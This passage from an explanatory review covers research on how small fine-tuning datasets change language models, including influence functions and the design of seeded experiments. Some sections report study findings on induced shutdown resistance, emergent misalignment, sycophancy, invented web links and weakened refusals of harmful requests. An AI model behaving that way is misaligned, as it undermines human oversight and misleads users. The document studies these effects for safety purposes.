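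The researchers found these datasets by automated search. One method had a language model write descriptions of possible datasets, then repeatedly revised the most promising ones. To test a candidate, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured how often it showed the behaviour. The search favoured datasets that looked like ordinary training data and whose effects other language models failed to predict. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

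The effects often carried over to other models. When the researchers fine-tuned five other Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets significantly raised the behaviour in all five. The rate was 85% for the 19th-century persona but 55% for the behaviour concerning drunk driving. Among the most surprising datasets, it was 53%.

People were bad at predicting the effects from the data. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, and naming any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The participants were right 63% of the time. GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67% of the datasets. Always giving that answer would have scored slightly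 higher than the participants did. When only the intended behaviour counted, the participants scored 21% and GPT-5.6 scored 57%, compared with 12.5% for chance.

This is strong evidence that carefully reading a small dataset is not enough to rule out side effects. It doesn't show how common side effects are, because the researchers searched for datasets that had them. The behaviours were often still infrequent after training, and some effects disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again.

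The criterion for a side effect also compares each fine-tuned model with the original model, so it can include effects that fine-tuning on other data would also produce. Ye and colleagues suspect something like this happened in the test for resisting shutdown. The original model often responded to those questions with disclaimers or stock refusals, and training on their datasets made it more willing to engage. A control model trained on 150 ordinary examples would show how much of the effect came from the particular data.

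### Effects that stayed on target

Other experiments have found off-target effects to be rare or easy to remove. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier could prevent it. When they trained models on medical data, early stopping kept untruthfulness from spreading more broadly in 67% of cases.

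Small details of the data can also matter a lot. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to lose their misalignment after training on just a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

These results don't contradict Kaplan's, because the effect depends on both the data and the model. Insecure code had relatively little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but bad medical advice made one of them misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect is an ordinary kind of generalisation that researchers can predict from how the base model represents the data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trains three models towards one tendency at a time and measures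 every other tendency in its set.

Some training on small datasets seems to change only what it was meant to change. When Ali and colleagues trained on women's toxicity ratings, they detected no effect on emotional awareness. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested this more directly by training Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 questions and answers that showed a single behaviour. In one case, the models learned to explain science in the playful style of a rubber duck. They also tested for a second, unrelated behaviour, such as telling users to let their friendships go. The second behaviour did not appear in any of the three pairs they tried.

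They then repeated the training on models that had first read 1,000 documents about a fictional character with both behaviours. The documents alone did not produce the second behaviour, but after training on rubber-duck explanations, the models also discouraged friendships. Across the three pairs and two models, the rate of the second behaviour rose from 0% to between 23% and 93%. Training on a behaviour similar to the first, such as explaining science in another style, produced rates of 10% or less, so the effect did not come from fine-tuning in general.

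The 0% results are less precise than they look, because each comes from only 100 answers, ten per question. If the answers were independent, 100 answers without the behaviour would rule out rates above about 3%. If a model always answered a given question the same way, they would rule out only rates above about 26%. The researchers also knew which second behaviour to look for because they had written the documents. A developer usually doesn't know what associations a base model has picked up in pre-training, and a dataset that is harmless for one model could bring out something unexpected in another.

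## Whether a behaviour can be traced to particular examples

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 judgments about politeness and it starts apologising in every reply. Deleting the judgments that caused this might fix the problem, but the developer can't reliably find them by reading the data, since even machine-learning researchers are poor at predicting how a dataset will change a model. The reliable method is to remove examples and retrain the model, but this takes so much computation that researchers have looked for shortcuts.

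### Retraining without an example

In *leave-one-out retraining*, a researcher trains one model on the full dataset and another with one example removed, then compares their behaviour. Testing each of 500 examples this way takes 501 training runs, which might be practical for a small model if repeating a run always gave the same result.

Variation between training seeds makes it impractical to trace a behaviour to individual examples by retraining. In the invented politeness experiment, choosing the 500 pairs carefully raised the score by 4 points. If the scores of identically trained models have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 4-point effect with 80% power takes about 9 runs with the curated pairs and 9 without. If all 500 pairs contribute equally to the gain, 50 of them account for 0.4 points, and detecting that takes about 880 runs of each kind. A single pair accounts for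 0.008 points, which takes about 2.2 million runs of each kind to detect.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues on these grounds that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than wrong in principle. It also gives developers who want repeatable results a reason to look beyond the average prediction. In a toy curve-fitting problem, removing one point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

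Even without noise, removing examples one at a time can miss a cause. If either of two judgments would be enough to teach the model to apologise, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Removing examples two at a time would reveal their effect, but a dataset of 500 examples has 124,750 possible pairs.

### How influence functions work

*Influence functions* estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from a single trained model. They come from statistics, and the idea is to calculate what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training, then extrapolate to removing it. The calculation has four steps:

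1. Choose a number *f* that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an apology, and calculate its gradient. The gradient lists how fast *f* would change if each of the model's parameters increased.
2. Calculate the gradient of the training example's loss. This shows which way the example pushes each parameter.
3. Calculate the curvature matrix *H* (the Hessian), which describes how sharply the average training loss bends as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse converts a push into a distance, because a parameter moves less if the rest of the data holds it firmly in place.
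4. Multiply the three together.

For an example *z* with loss *L*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the result as:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would increase *f*. Removing one example from a dataset of *N* should change *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

Take a model with only two parameters and 500 training examples. The gradient of *f* is (1, 1), so increasing either parameter makes apologies more likely at the same rate. The curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. Two of the examples compare as follows:

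| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the example's loss | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| The same, multiplied by the inverse curvature | (−0.5, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Influence on *f* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Predicted change in *f* if removed | −0.001 | −0.004 |

Example B has four times the influence of example A, even though A's gradient is twice as large. This is because the other examples keep the parameter that A affects from moving much, while the parameter that B affects moves easily. A method that ignored curvature would rank A first.

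### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neither is usually true of a large network, because developers stop training before it has fully converged, and the loss tends to be flat in some directions and to curve downwards in others. The inverse of *H* may therefore not exist. Adding a small constant to the curvature makes the calculation possible but changes what the answer means. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that practical influence calculations can track something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

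The same work raises a problem for any training in which the model generates its own data. The standard formula assumes that removing one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. In online DPO, for instance, removing an early judgment changes what the model writes next, and so changes the later data.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* partly defends influence functions by proving that they can approximate how removing an example shifts the whole distribution of trained models, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. The proof requires training to continue until it settles, with steps that shrink in the right way, and a few passes through 500 judgments may be far too little training for that. The experiments also used small networks, on tasks like predicting the strength of concrete and recognising handwritten digits.

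*H* is also too large to compute exactly for a model with 7 billion parameters, because it would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, which range from ignoring curvature altogether to estimating it layer by layer, as K-FAC does.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best results come from analysing the whole training run instead of only the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed and calculate how each example's weight affects the result through every training step. To test this, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instruction data many times, leaving out a different random 1% each time. Their predicted losses on test questions had an average correlation of 0.97 with the resulting models' true losses. Two established methods, one of them EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, did no better than guessing.

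The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and a researcher has to repeat it for every test question. For a small dataset and a handful of test questions, that is still much less compute than 501 training runs. But the predictions get worse as more data is removed, noticeably so at 20%, and they apply to one seed, so predicting the dataset's average effect means repeating the calculation with other seeds. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores for the same data are inconsistent across seeds, and proposes defining influence as a statistical test between two distributions, one with the example and one without.

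Predicting a loss is also different from finding the examples that taught a behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find such examples. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, with and without all the sentences that showed a particular point of grammar. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence functions could pick out the removed sentences.

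The results depended heavily on the grammatical construction. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set. For reflexives ("the boy hurt himself"), at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. But many of the apparent misses were related sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which could plausibly help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Facts were also hard to trace, at no more than 35%. The study used only one training seed, and it covered pre-training, so the figures may not carry over to fine-tuning.

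Luo and colleagues investigated which examples teach a model to decline unanswerable questions. They changed the fine-tuning data and retrained, which is the test that matters most to someone with a curated feedback set. In four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to score the SFT examples and selected the 2.5% scored as most helpful to this behaviour and the 2.5% scored as most harmful. Then they deleted those examples or doubled their weight, keeping the order of the training data fixed. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

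Rewriting the answers to the same examples worked much better. When the new answers declined to respond, the models declined more often, and when the new answers responded anyway, they declined less. The effect was larger than that of rewriting randomly chosen examples. The researchers found much the same with refusals of harmful requests. These are the scores of OLMo2-7B on HarmBench, a test of such refusals, where the model scored 0.841 with unchanged data:

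| Examples changed | Deleted | Rewritten to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly most helpful to refusal | 0.825 | 0.416 |
| Supposedly most harmful to refusal | 0.825 | 0.584 |
| Random | 0.806 | 0.631 |

Deleting the supposedly best examples gave the same score as deleting the supposedly worst ones, and deleting random examples did slightly more damage than either. The ranking therefore did not identify examples the model depended on, though it did identify answers worth rewriting, which is useful for repairing a dataset. But a rewritten answer is new data, so its effect is weak evidence of what the model learned from the original.

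Deleting 2.5% of the examples may fail to change behaviours like refusal because they are spread over many examples, and the remaining 97.5% can make up for the missing ones. Removing two answers might matter more in a set of 80 where each covers its own subject, but none of these experiments used a set that small.

### Preference data and trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, applied influence functions to human preferences. They took four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and trained them on about 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model went through SFT, followed by either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the average change from the original models, as a percentage of the starting score:

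| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | up 150% |
| Failure to recognise a wrong action as wrong | down 31% |
| Truthfulness | down 25% |
| Leaks of private information | up 12% |
| Toxicity | no clear change |

Training on general preferences improved one measure of trustworthiness and made three worse. Most of the change in stereotyping and truthfulness came from SFT, and most of the change in privacy came from the later stage.

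Two of these results may have a single cause. The stereotype test asks the model whether it agrees with a biased statement, so answering "yes" counts as prejudice. The ethics test asks whether an action is morally wrong, and "yes" is always correct because every action in the test is wrong. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement was real, and a control model trained on other conversations would show how much of the change in the models' answers came from these particular judgments.

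To find the examples responsible, the researchers used DataInf, a cheap approximation to influence functions. They scored each training example by how strongly it pushed the model in the direction in which its behaviour had moved, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were mostly small and positive. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they ranged from −0.017 for truthfulness after PPO to 0.124 for privacy after DPO. (For PPO, the scores describe the examples' effect on a reward model, not on the language model itself.)

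Li and colleagues also picked out conversations that seemed harmful, including one about whether blonde people are stupid, and found that the scores mostly agreed with their intuition. The scores give a developer a list of possibly harmful examples. But Li and colleagues don't report retraining the models without these examples, so we don't know whether removing them would have made the models less biased or more truthful. Luo and colleagues' deletions give a reason to doubt that it would have.

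### When in training a stance appears

A less ambitious approach is to identify which *stage* of training produced a behaviour. Developers can save copies of a model as it trains and test each one for the behaviour, which requires no retraining.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that language models expressed as they were trained. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", based on prompts from the people whose ratings Kirk and colleagues had collected in 2023. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, collected five answers to each question at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

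The stances mostly formed early in SFT, and they depended on the dataset. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that increase came in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca's machine-written instructions raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a position on immigration. Because the base model and the questions were the same, the difference must come from the data or from training settings that differed with it. If it comes from the data, the cause could be the general tone of the answers rather than anything they say about immigration.

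Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets and concluded that this caused little or no further change. That conclusion seems too strong for some topics. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, raised it by 0.27. On abortion, the probabilities changed by at most 0.13.

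The researchers suspected that preference training had small effects because the two answers in an ordinary pair tend to take the same side. So they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against, and trained models with the supportive answer marked as better. With this dataset, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not raise it at all. When they swapped the labels, DPO moved the model part of the way towards opposition.

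The swap is a clean comparison because the two datasets contain the same text and differ only in which answer is labelled better. It shows that DPO can change a model's stance when the labels consistently favour one side. It also shows why a timeline alone can mislead. Someone who saw stances barely move during PPO might have blamed weak data, but PPO left them almost unchanged even when the data was as one-sided as the researchers could make it.

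### Predicting effects before training

All of these methods start from an already trained model. Developers would rather learn about unwanted effects before training, and several groups have tried to predict effects by running the data through the model and examining its internal activity.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) works with traits that the developer names in advance, such as sycophancy. The researchers average a model's internal activity over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't, which gives a direction in that activity. Training on answers that lie further along this direction than the model's own answers should strengthen the trait. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models, and the further a dataset's answers lay beyond the model's own, the more of the trait it tended to produce.

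*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks up internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognisable concept. It then looks for features that predict which answers annotators preferred, without needing a named trait. The predictive features describe the annotators' preferences, which may differ from what a model learns from them. The researchers tested one use of the method by training a model, and found that relabelling harmful examples in one dataset improved safety. This result supports that particular repair, but it is weaker evidence that the features can predict how a chatbot's behaviour will change.

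In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) forecast how DPO would change a model, then checked the forecast against a full training run. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned with SFT, over the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in the Dolci collection and recorded which groups of features were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They predicted that the concepts these groups represent would become more common after training. They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. The researchers are largely from Goodfire, a company that is building the method into a product.

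The predictions matched the actual changes closely, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to the rarity of those prompts, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test was also fairly easy, because the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same features were used for both the prediction and the measurement. With 500 pairs instead of 260,000, each prediction would be based on far fewer examples.

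Still, the method turned up things few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request framed as fiction while the rejected answer refused, and after DPO the model did comply with harmful requests more often. It also began to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions and to invent web links when asked about sensitive subjects.

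A good forecast doesn't prove that the flagged examples caused the change, and attempts to undo the changes gave mixed results. Bhalla and colleagues first planted some traits in the data. For example, they added goblins to the answers for 5% of prompts, and one model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to a set of test questions. Several methods greatly reduced this. But the researchers had built their goblin detector from separate examples of the same trait, so they already knew which trait to look for.

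Natural side effects were harder to remove. Subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training signal restored refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently, and worked better than filtering the data. For four behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best available method reduced each one on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. When the researchers filtered out the questionable fan fiction and repeated DPO, the model still became somewhat more likely to write it. They later found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data, and suspect that other preference pairs were strengthening a tendency the model had learned there.

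## What an experiment would need to settle the question

Tracing a behaviour to single examples by retraining takes too many runs to be practical, but measuring the effect of a whole dataset takes far fewer. For the invented politeness dataset of 500 pairs, a convincing experiment would involve training one model on those pairs and several others on comparison data, repeating every run, and testing all the models in the same way.

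### The arms

One arm is the starting model with no further training, which shows how polite it already was. For a fair comparison, it needs to be tested in its own chat format, then again with a written instruction to be polite. Solaiman and Dennison also suggest that putting example answers in the prompt might be as effective as training on them. Their 80 answers would not all fit in GPT-3's prompt, but they easily fit in a current model's.

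A format-matched control rules out the effects of fine-tuning in general and of the answers' length and layout. If the dataset consists of written answers, the same writers could produce the control by following the same guidelines on an unrelated subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* makes controls for 12 of its 13 harmful datasets by keeping the prompts and replacing the harmful answers with harmless ones. The control models showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can explain the misalignment in the models trained on harmful answers.

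Comparing the curated dataset with a random sample of the same size tests whether choosing the items carefully made a difference. Researchers should draw a new sample for every run so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky draw.

The next two arms keep every prompt and reply and change only the labels. If a model trained on shuffled labels becomes just as polite, the gain came from the text or the training procedure, not from the human judgments. If a model trained on reversed labels becomes ruder, the labels evidently matter. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a way to do both by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in each pair with a chosen probability. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and at 1 every label is reversed. Values in between would show whether politeness falls steadily as the labels get worse.

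With only 500 pairs, flipping exactly half the labels is better than tossing a coin for each, because coin tosses would typically leave the numbers of right and wrong labels about 20 apart. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out that newly drawn random scores can differ from the real ones in their spread and number of ties, so a closer control shuffles the real scores among answers to the same prompt.

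The reversed arm need not have as large an effect as the curated one. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, training meant to strengthen GPT-2's preference between two sentence patterns moved the measure by 0.73 on average, while the reversed training moved it by −0.29. The reversed effect was negative in all five seeds, so the content of the data evidently mattered.

Written answers have no label to flip, so researchers can instead give each question another question's answer, or have the same writer argue for the opposite values, as Solaiman and Dennison suggest. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that Llama-8B sometimes scored higher on standard benchmarks after training on instructions with all their words shuffled than after training on the originals. Without a scrambled-data arm, a researcher might credit the wording of the instructions with a gain that didn't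 depend on it.

Finally, the experiment should test the curated set at several sizes, perhaps 50, 150 and 500 pairs. Je and Raffel used seven sizes, from 50 to 5,000. If the score stops rising after 50 pairs, the model may have learned only the format, and the other 450 judgments may have added little. The control arms should use the same sizes, so that researchers can see whether the gap between curated and control data grows. A smaller set means fewer training steps unless researchers make more passes through it, so they should keep the number of steps equal across arms. All the arms should start from the same saved model.

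### How many seeds

Suppose identically trained models have scores with a standard deviation of σ, and the researchers want to detect a difference of Δ between two arms. The number of runs they need in each arm is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The two *z* values are quantiles of the bell curve, 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power. Twice the square of their sum is about 15.7. If σ is 5 points, the experiment needs:

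- 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point gain
- 44 seeds per arm to detect a 3-point gain
- about 99 seeds per arm to detect a 2-point gain

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek models with a stricter 90% chance of detection. They would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either.

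The formula assumes that σ is known, but it rarely is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got an interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points from three runs. Detecting a 5-point gain would take 4 runs per arm at the low end of that interval and about 480 at the high end. Even ten pilot runs leave an interval from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and the required number of seeds differs by a factor of seven between the two ends.

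Borrowing a figure from another experiment is no safer. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and measured how unevenly it served different groups of speakers. They calculated that a comparison would need between 1 and 94 seeds, depending on the measure, and warn that these counts hold only to an order of magnitude. One requirement fell from five seeds to one with about twice as much training data. Speech models may differ from chat models, but the advice to measure σ again in each setting seems sound for both.

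Researchers should also decide the number of runs before they look at the results. If they keep adding seeds until the difference becomes significant, they will eventually find a significant difference by chance.

### Why more seeds can't replace more base models

Sixteen runs with different seeds on one base model can show that the 500 pairs made that model more polite, but not that they would do the same to another model, because every run starts from the same pre-trained weights.

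Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show how much the pre-training seed can matter. They pre-trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then taught each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and tested it on questions that did. The models' losses at the end of pre-training were within a 5% band, but their peak accuracy on the new questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

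Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pre-training seed, except in models near the borderline between success and failure. Fine-tuning just one of the 278 models a hundred times would have shown very little about the others. These were toy models, so the sevenfold range may not carry over to larger ones.

Larger models differ too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the kind of random rewards that helped Qwen caused an OLMo model's score on grade-school mathematics to collapse.

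The formula for an experiment with several base models therefore needs another term. If both arms use the same *B* base models and have *N* runs each in total, the variance of the measured difference is:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}{B} + \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{N}$$

Here σ_int, the interaction standard deviation, is how much the dataset's true effect varies from one base model to another. Some base models are more polite than others to begin with, but that cancels out because each one appears in both arms. If both standard deviations are 2 points, the standard errors are:

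| Base models | Seeds on each | Runs per arm | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.9 |

With a single base model, the error never falls below 2 points, however many seeds the researchers run. Using four base models with one seed each brings it below 2 points.

Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the simpler problem of estimating how often models trained on a given pre-training corpus refuse harmful requests. The estimated error was smaller with two base models and one post-training seed each than with one base model and four seeds, although the intervals overlapped.

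Four base models are few for a claim about language models in general, because they give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies between models. With that uncertainty included, a standard error of 1.7 points gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way. Eight base models with two seeds each would narrow it to about 2.4 points either way. The models should also resemble the ones the claim is about, since eight versions of Qwen would mostly support a claim about Qwen.

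An experiment to support a claim about one specific model only has to repeat training with different seeds. If a developer wants to know what the pairs do to Llama 3.1 8B, the first term of the formula drops out, and four seeds per arm give an error of 1.4 points. The conclusion then has to be stated as one about Llama 3.1 8B.

### Tests, judges and null results

The pairs are meant to make the model polite, but they might also make it dishonest or reluctant to disagree. The researchers should choose tests for such side effects before training, because anyone who searches the finished models' answers will nearly always find something odd.

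*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* is a good template. It has roughly 400 questions for each of its eight behaviours, which include deception and sycophancy. It leaves out questions on the same subject as the training data, and drops a behaviour if fewer than 100 questions remain. It also measures refusals, general ability and whether the answers make sense, so that a broken model isn't mistaken for a malicious one. Its main gap is having only one training seed for each model and dataset.

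Testing eight behaviours requires a stricter threshold for each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If the 5% risk is divided by eight and σ is still 5, detecting a 5-point change takes 26 seeds per arm instead of 16. But σ may be larger for side effects than for the target. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, error rates across the six seeds differed by 0.04 points on new recordings from the training source and by 8.57 points on another collection of speech. The seed with the lowest error rate on the new recordings had the highest on the other collection.

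The test questions should be newer than the base models, if possible, because a model that has already been trained on the questions can respond to further training in ways that have little to do with the feedback dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and correctly reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

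People judging the answers shouldn't know which arm produced them, and an LLM judge's labels need checking against the labels these people give. Chang and colleagues used a model called WildGuard to detect refusals. Based on WildGuard's labels, they estimated that their models failed to refuse 53% of the harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. After they checked these labels against human ones, the estimate fell to 28%.

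Training can change how a model phrases a refusal, and the judge might miss more of the refusals worded the new way. The human check has to cover a random sample from each arm, because the judge's agreement with humans, averaged over all the arms, could hide the difference.

Researchers should treat null results as carefully as positive ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that selected data would beat a random sample, registered that prediction before running the test, and published the result that contradicted it.

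A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way. Such an experiment can't exclude a 10-point gain, so a paper that reports "no significant effect" should include the interval.

### What the published studies had

The table compares ten of the main studies with this design. Counts are for each study's main experiment unless otherwise noted.

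| Study | Comparison arms | Runs per arm | Starting models | Other behaviour tested | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | Starting model; unrelated prose of similar length | 1 | GPT-3 in eight sizes | Word associations, ability | People, blind |
| Zhou and colleagues | Unfiltered data of the same size; larger sets | 1 | LLaMA in two sizes | Safety | People; ChatGPT for the comparison arms |
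| Xia and colleagues | Five random samples of the same size | 1 per method | 2 | General benchmarks only | Benchmarks |
| Huang and colleagues | Anthropic's principles instead of the public's | 1 | 1 | Ability, social bias | People |
| Ali and colleagues | Starting model; another group's ratings | 1 | 7 | General knowledge | GPT-4o-mini |
| Liu and colleagues | Same questions with opposing answers, in eleven proportions | 3 | 3 | Opinions on new questions | None needed |
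| Kirk and colleagues (*PRISM-X*) | Starting model, also with a written prompt; pooled ratings | 1 | 1 | Sycophancy, friendliness | People, blind |
| Oh and colleagues | The same number of random pairs | 3 | 4 | General ability | Language models |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Starting model; random sample of the same size | 3, for one configuration | 4 | General ability | Fixed answers |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | Starting model; same prompts with harmless answers | 1 | 8 | Eight behaviours | Two language models |

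The four studies that relied on people to judge their main results trained each model once, while the three that repeated their training runs used automatic scoring. No study in the table combined repeated training runs, human judges and a comparison of curated data with a random sample.

Liu and colleagues came closest to the full design, but their opposing party answers differed more clearly than the answers in a curated feedback set usually do.

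### What it would cost, and who needs it

The politeness experiment has seven trained arms: the format-matched control, the random sample, the shuffled labels, the reversed labels and the curated pairs at three sizes. Each arm has 16 runs, for a total of 112. Diddee and Ippolito's training on all 15,000 Dolly examples cost about $5. At that price, computing for the whole experiment would cost about $560, but a run on 500 pairs should cost much less than one on all of Dolly.

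Human judging would cost far more. If each of the 112 models answered 150 prompts and three people each spent a minute on every reply, the judging would take 840 hours. A more realistic plan is to have an LLM judge grade every reply and people grade a few hundred per arm. The shuffled and reversed arms are the best value in the design because, unlike the format-matched control, they need no new human work. A team that could afford only a dozen runs might compare the curated pairs with shuffled labels on three base models, with two seeds each.

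Larger projects can't repeat runs as freely. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* says that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. When a curated set is part of a mix of nearly three million examples, as the work of Sencar and colleagues' seven experts was, every extra run has to train on the whole mix again. Base models that differ only in their pre-training seed take even more compute to produce. Chang and colleagues mention a project that needed about 15,000 GPU-hours for each 7-billion-parameter model, but they themselves used smaller models that others had already released.

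A developer choosing between two datasets for one product may reasonably need much less proof than this, because they have to pick one and picking the slightly worse one may do little harm. Suppose one dataset is 3 points better and σ is 5. With one run of each, the better dataset scores higher about 66% of the time. With four runs of each, it has the higher average about 80% of the time. Four runs per arm, rather than 44, may therefore be enough to choose between two datasets that cost the same.

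The developer can even keep the training run that scored highest. Users will talk to one finished model, so they benefit if a lucky seed made it more polite. The model still needs testing on new questions, because its high score may reflect chance in the first test rather than better behaviour. A product also needs tests for side effects, however the developer chose the data.

This reply works for a single decision about a single model, but less well when a company is about to pay seven experts for another year or expects the same 500 pairs to improve next year's base model. If the developer publishes the pairs and says that they make language models polite, other people will spend money on that advice, and their training runs may not be as lucky.
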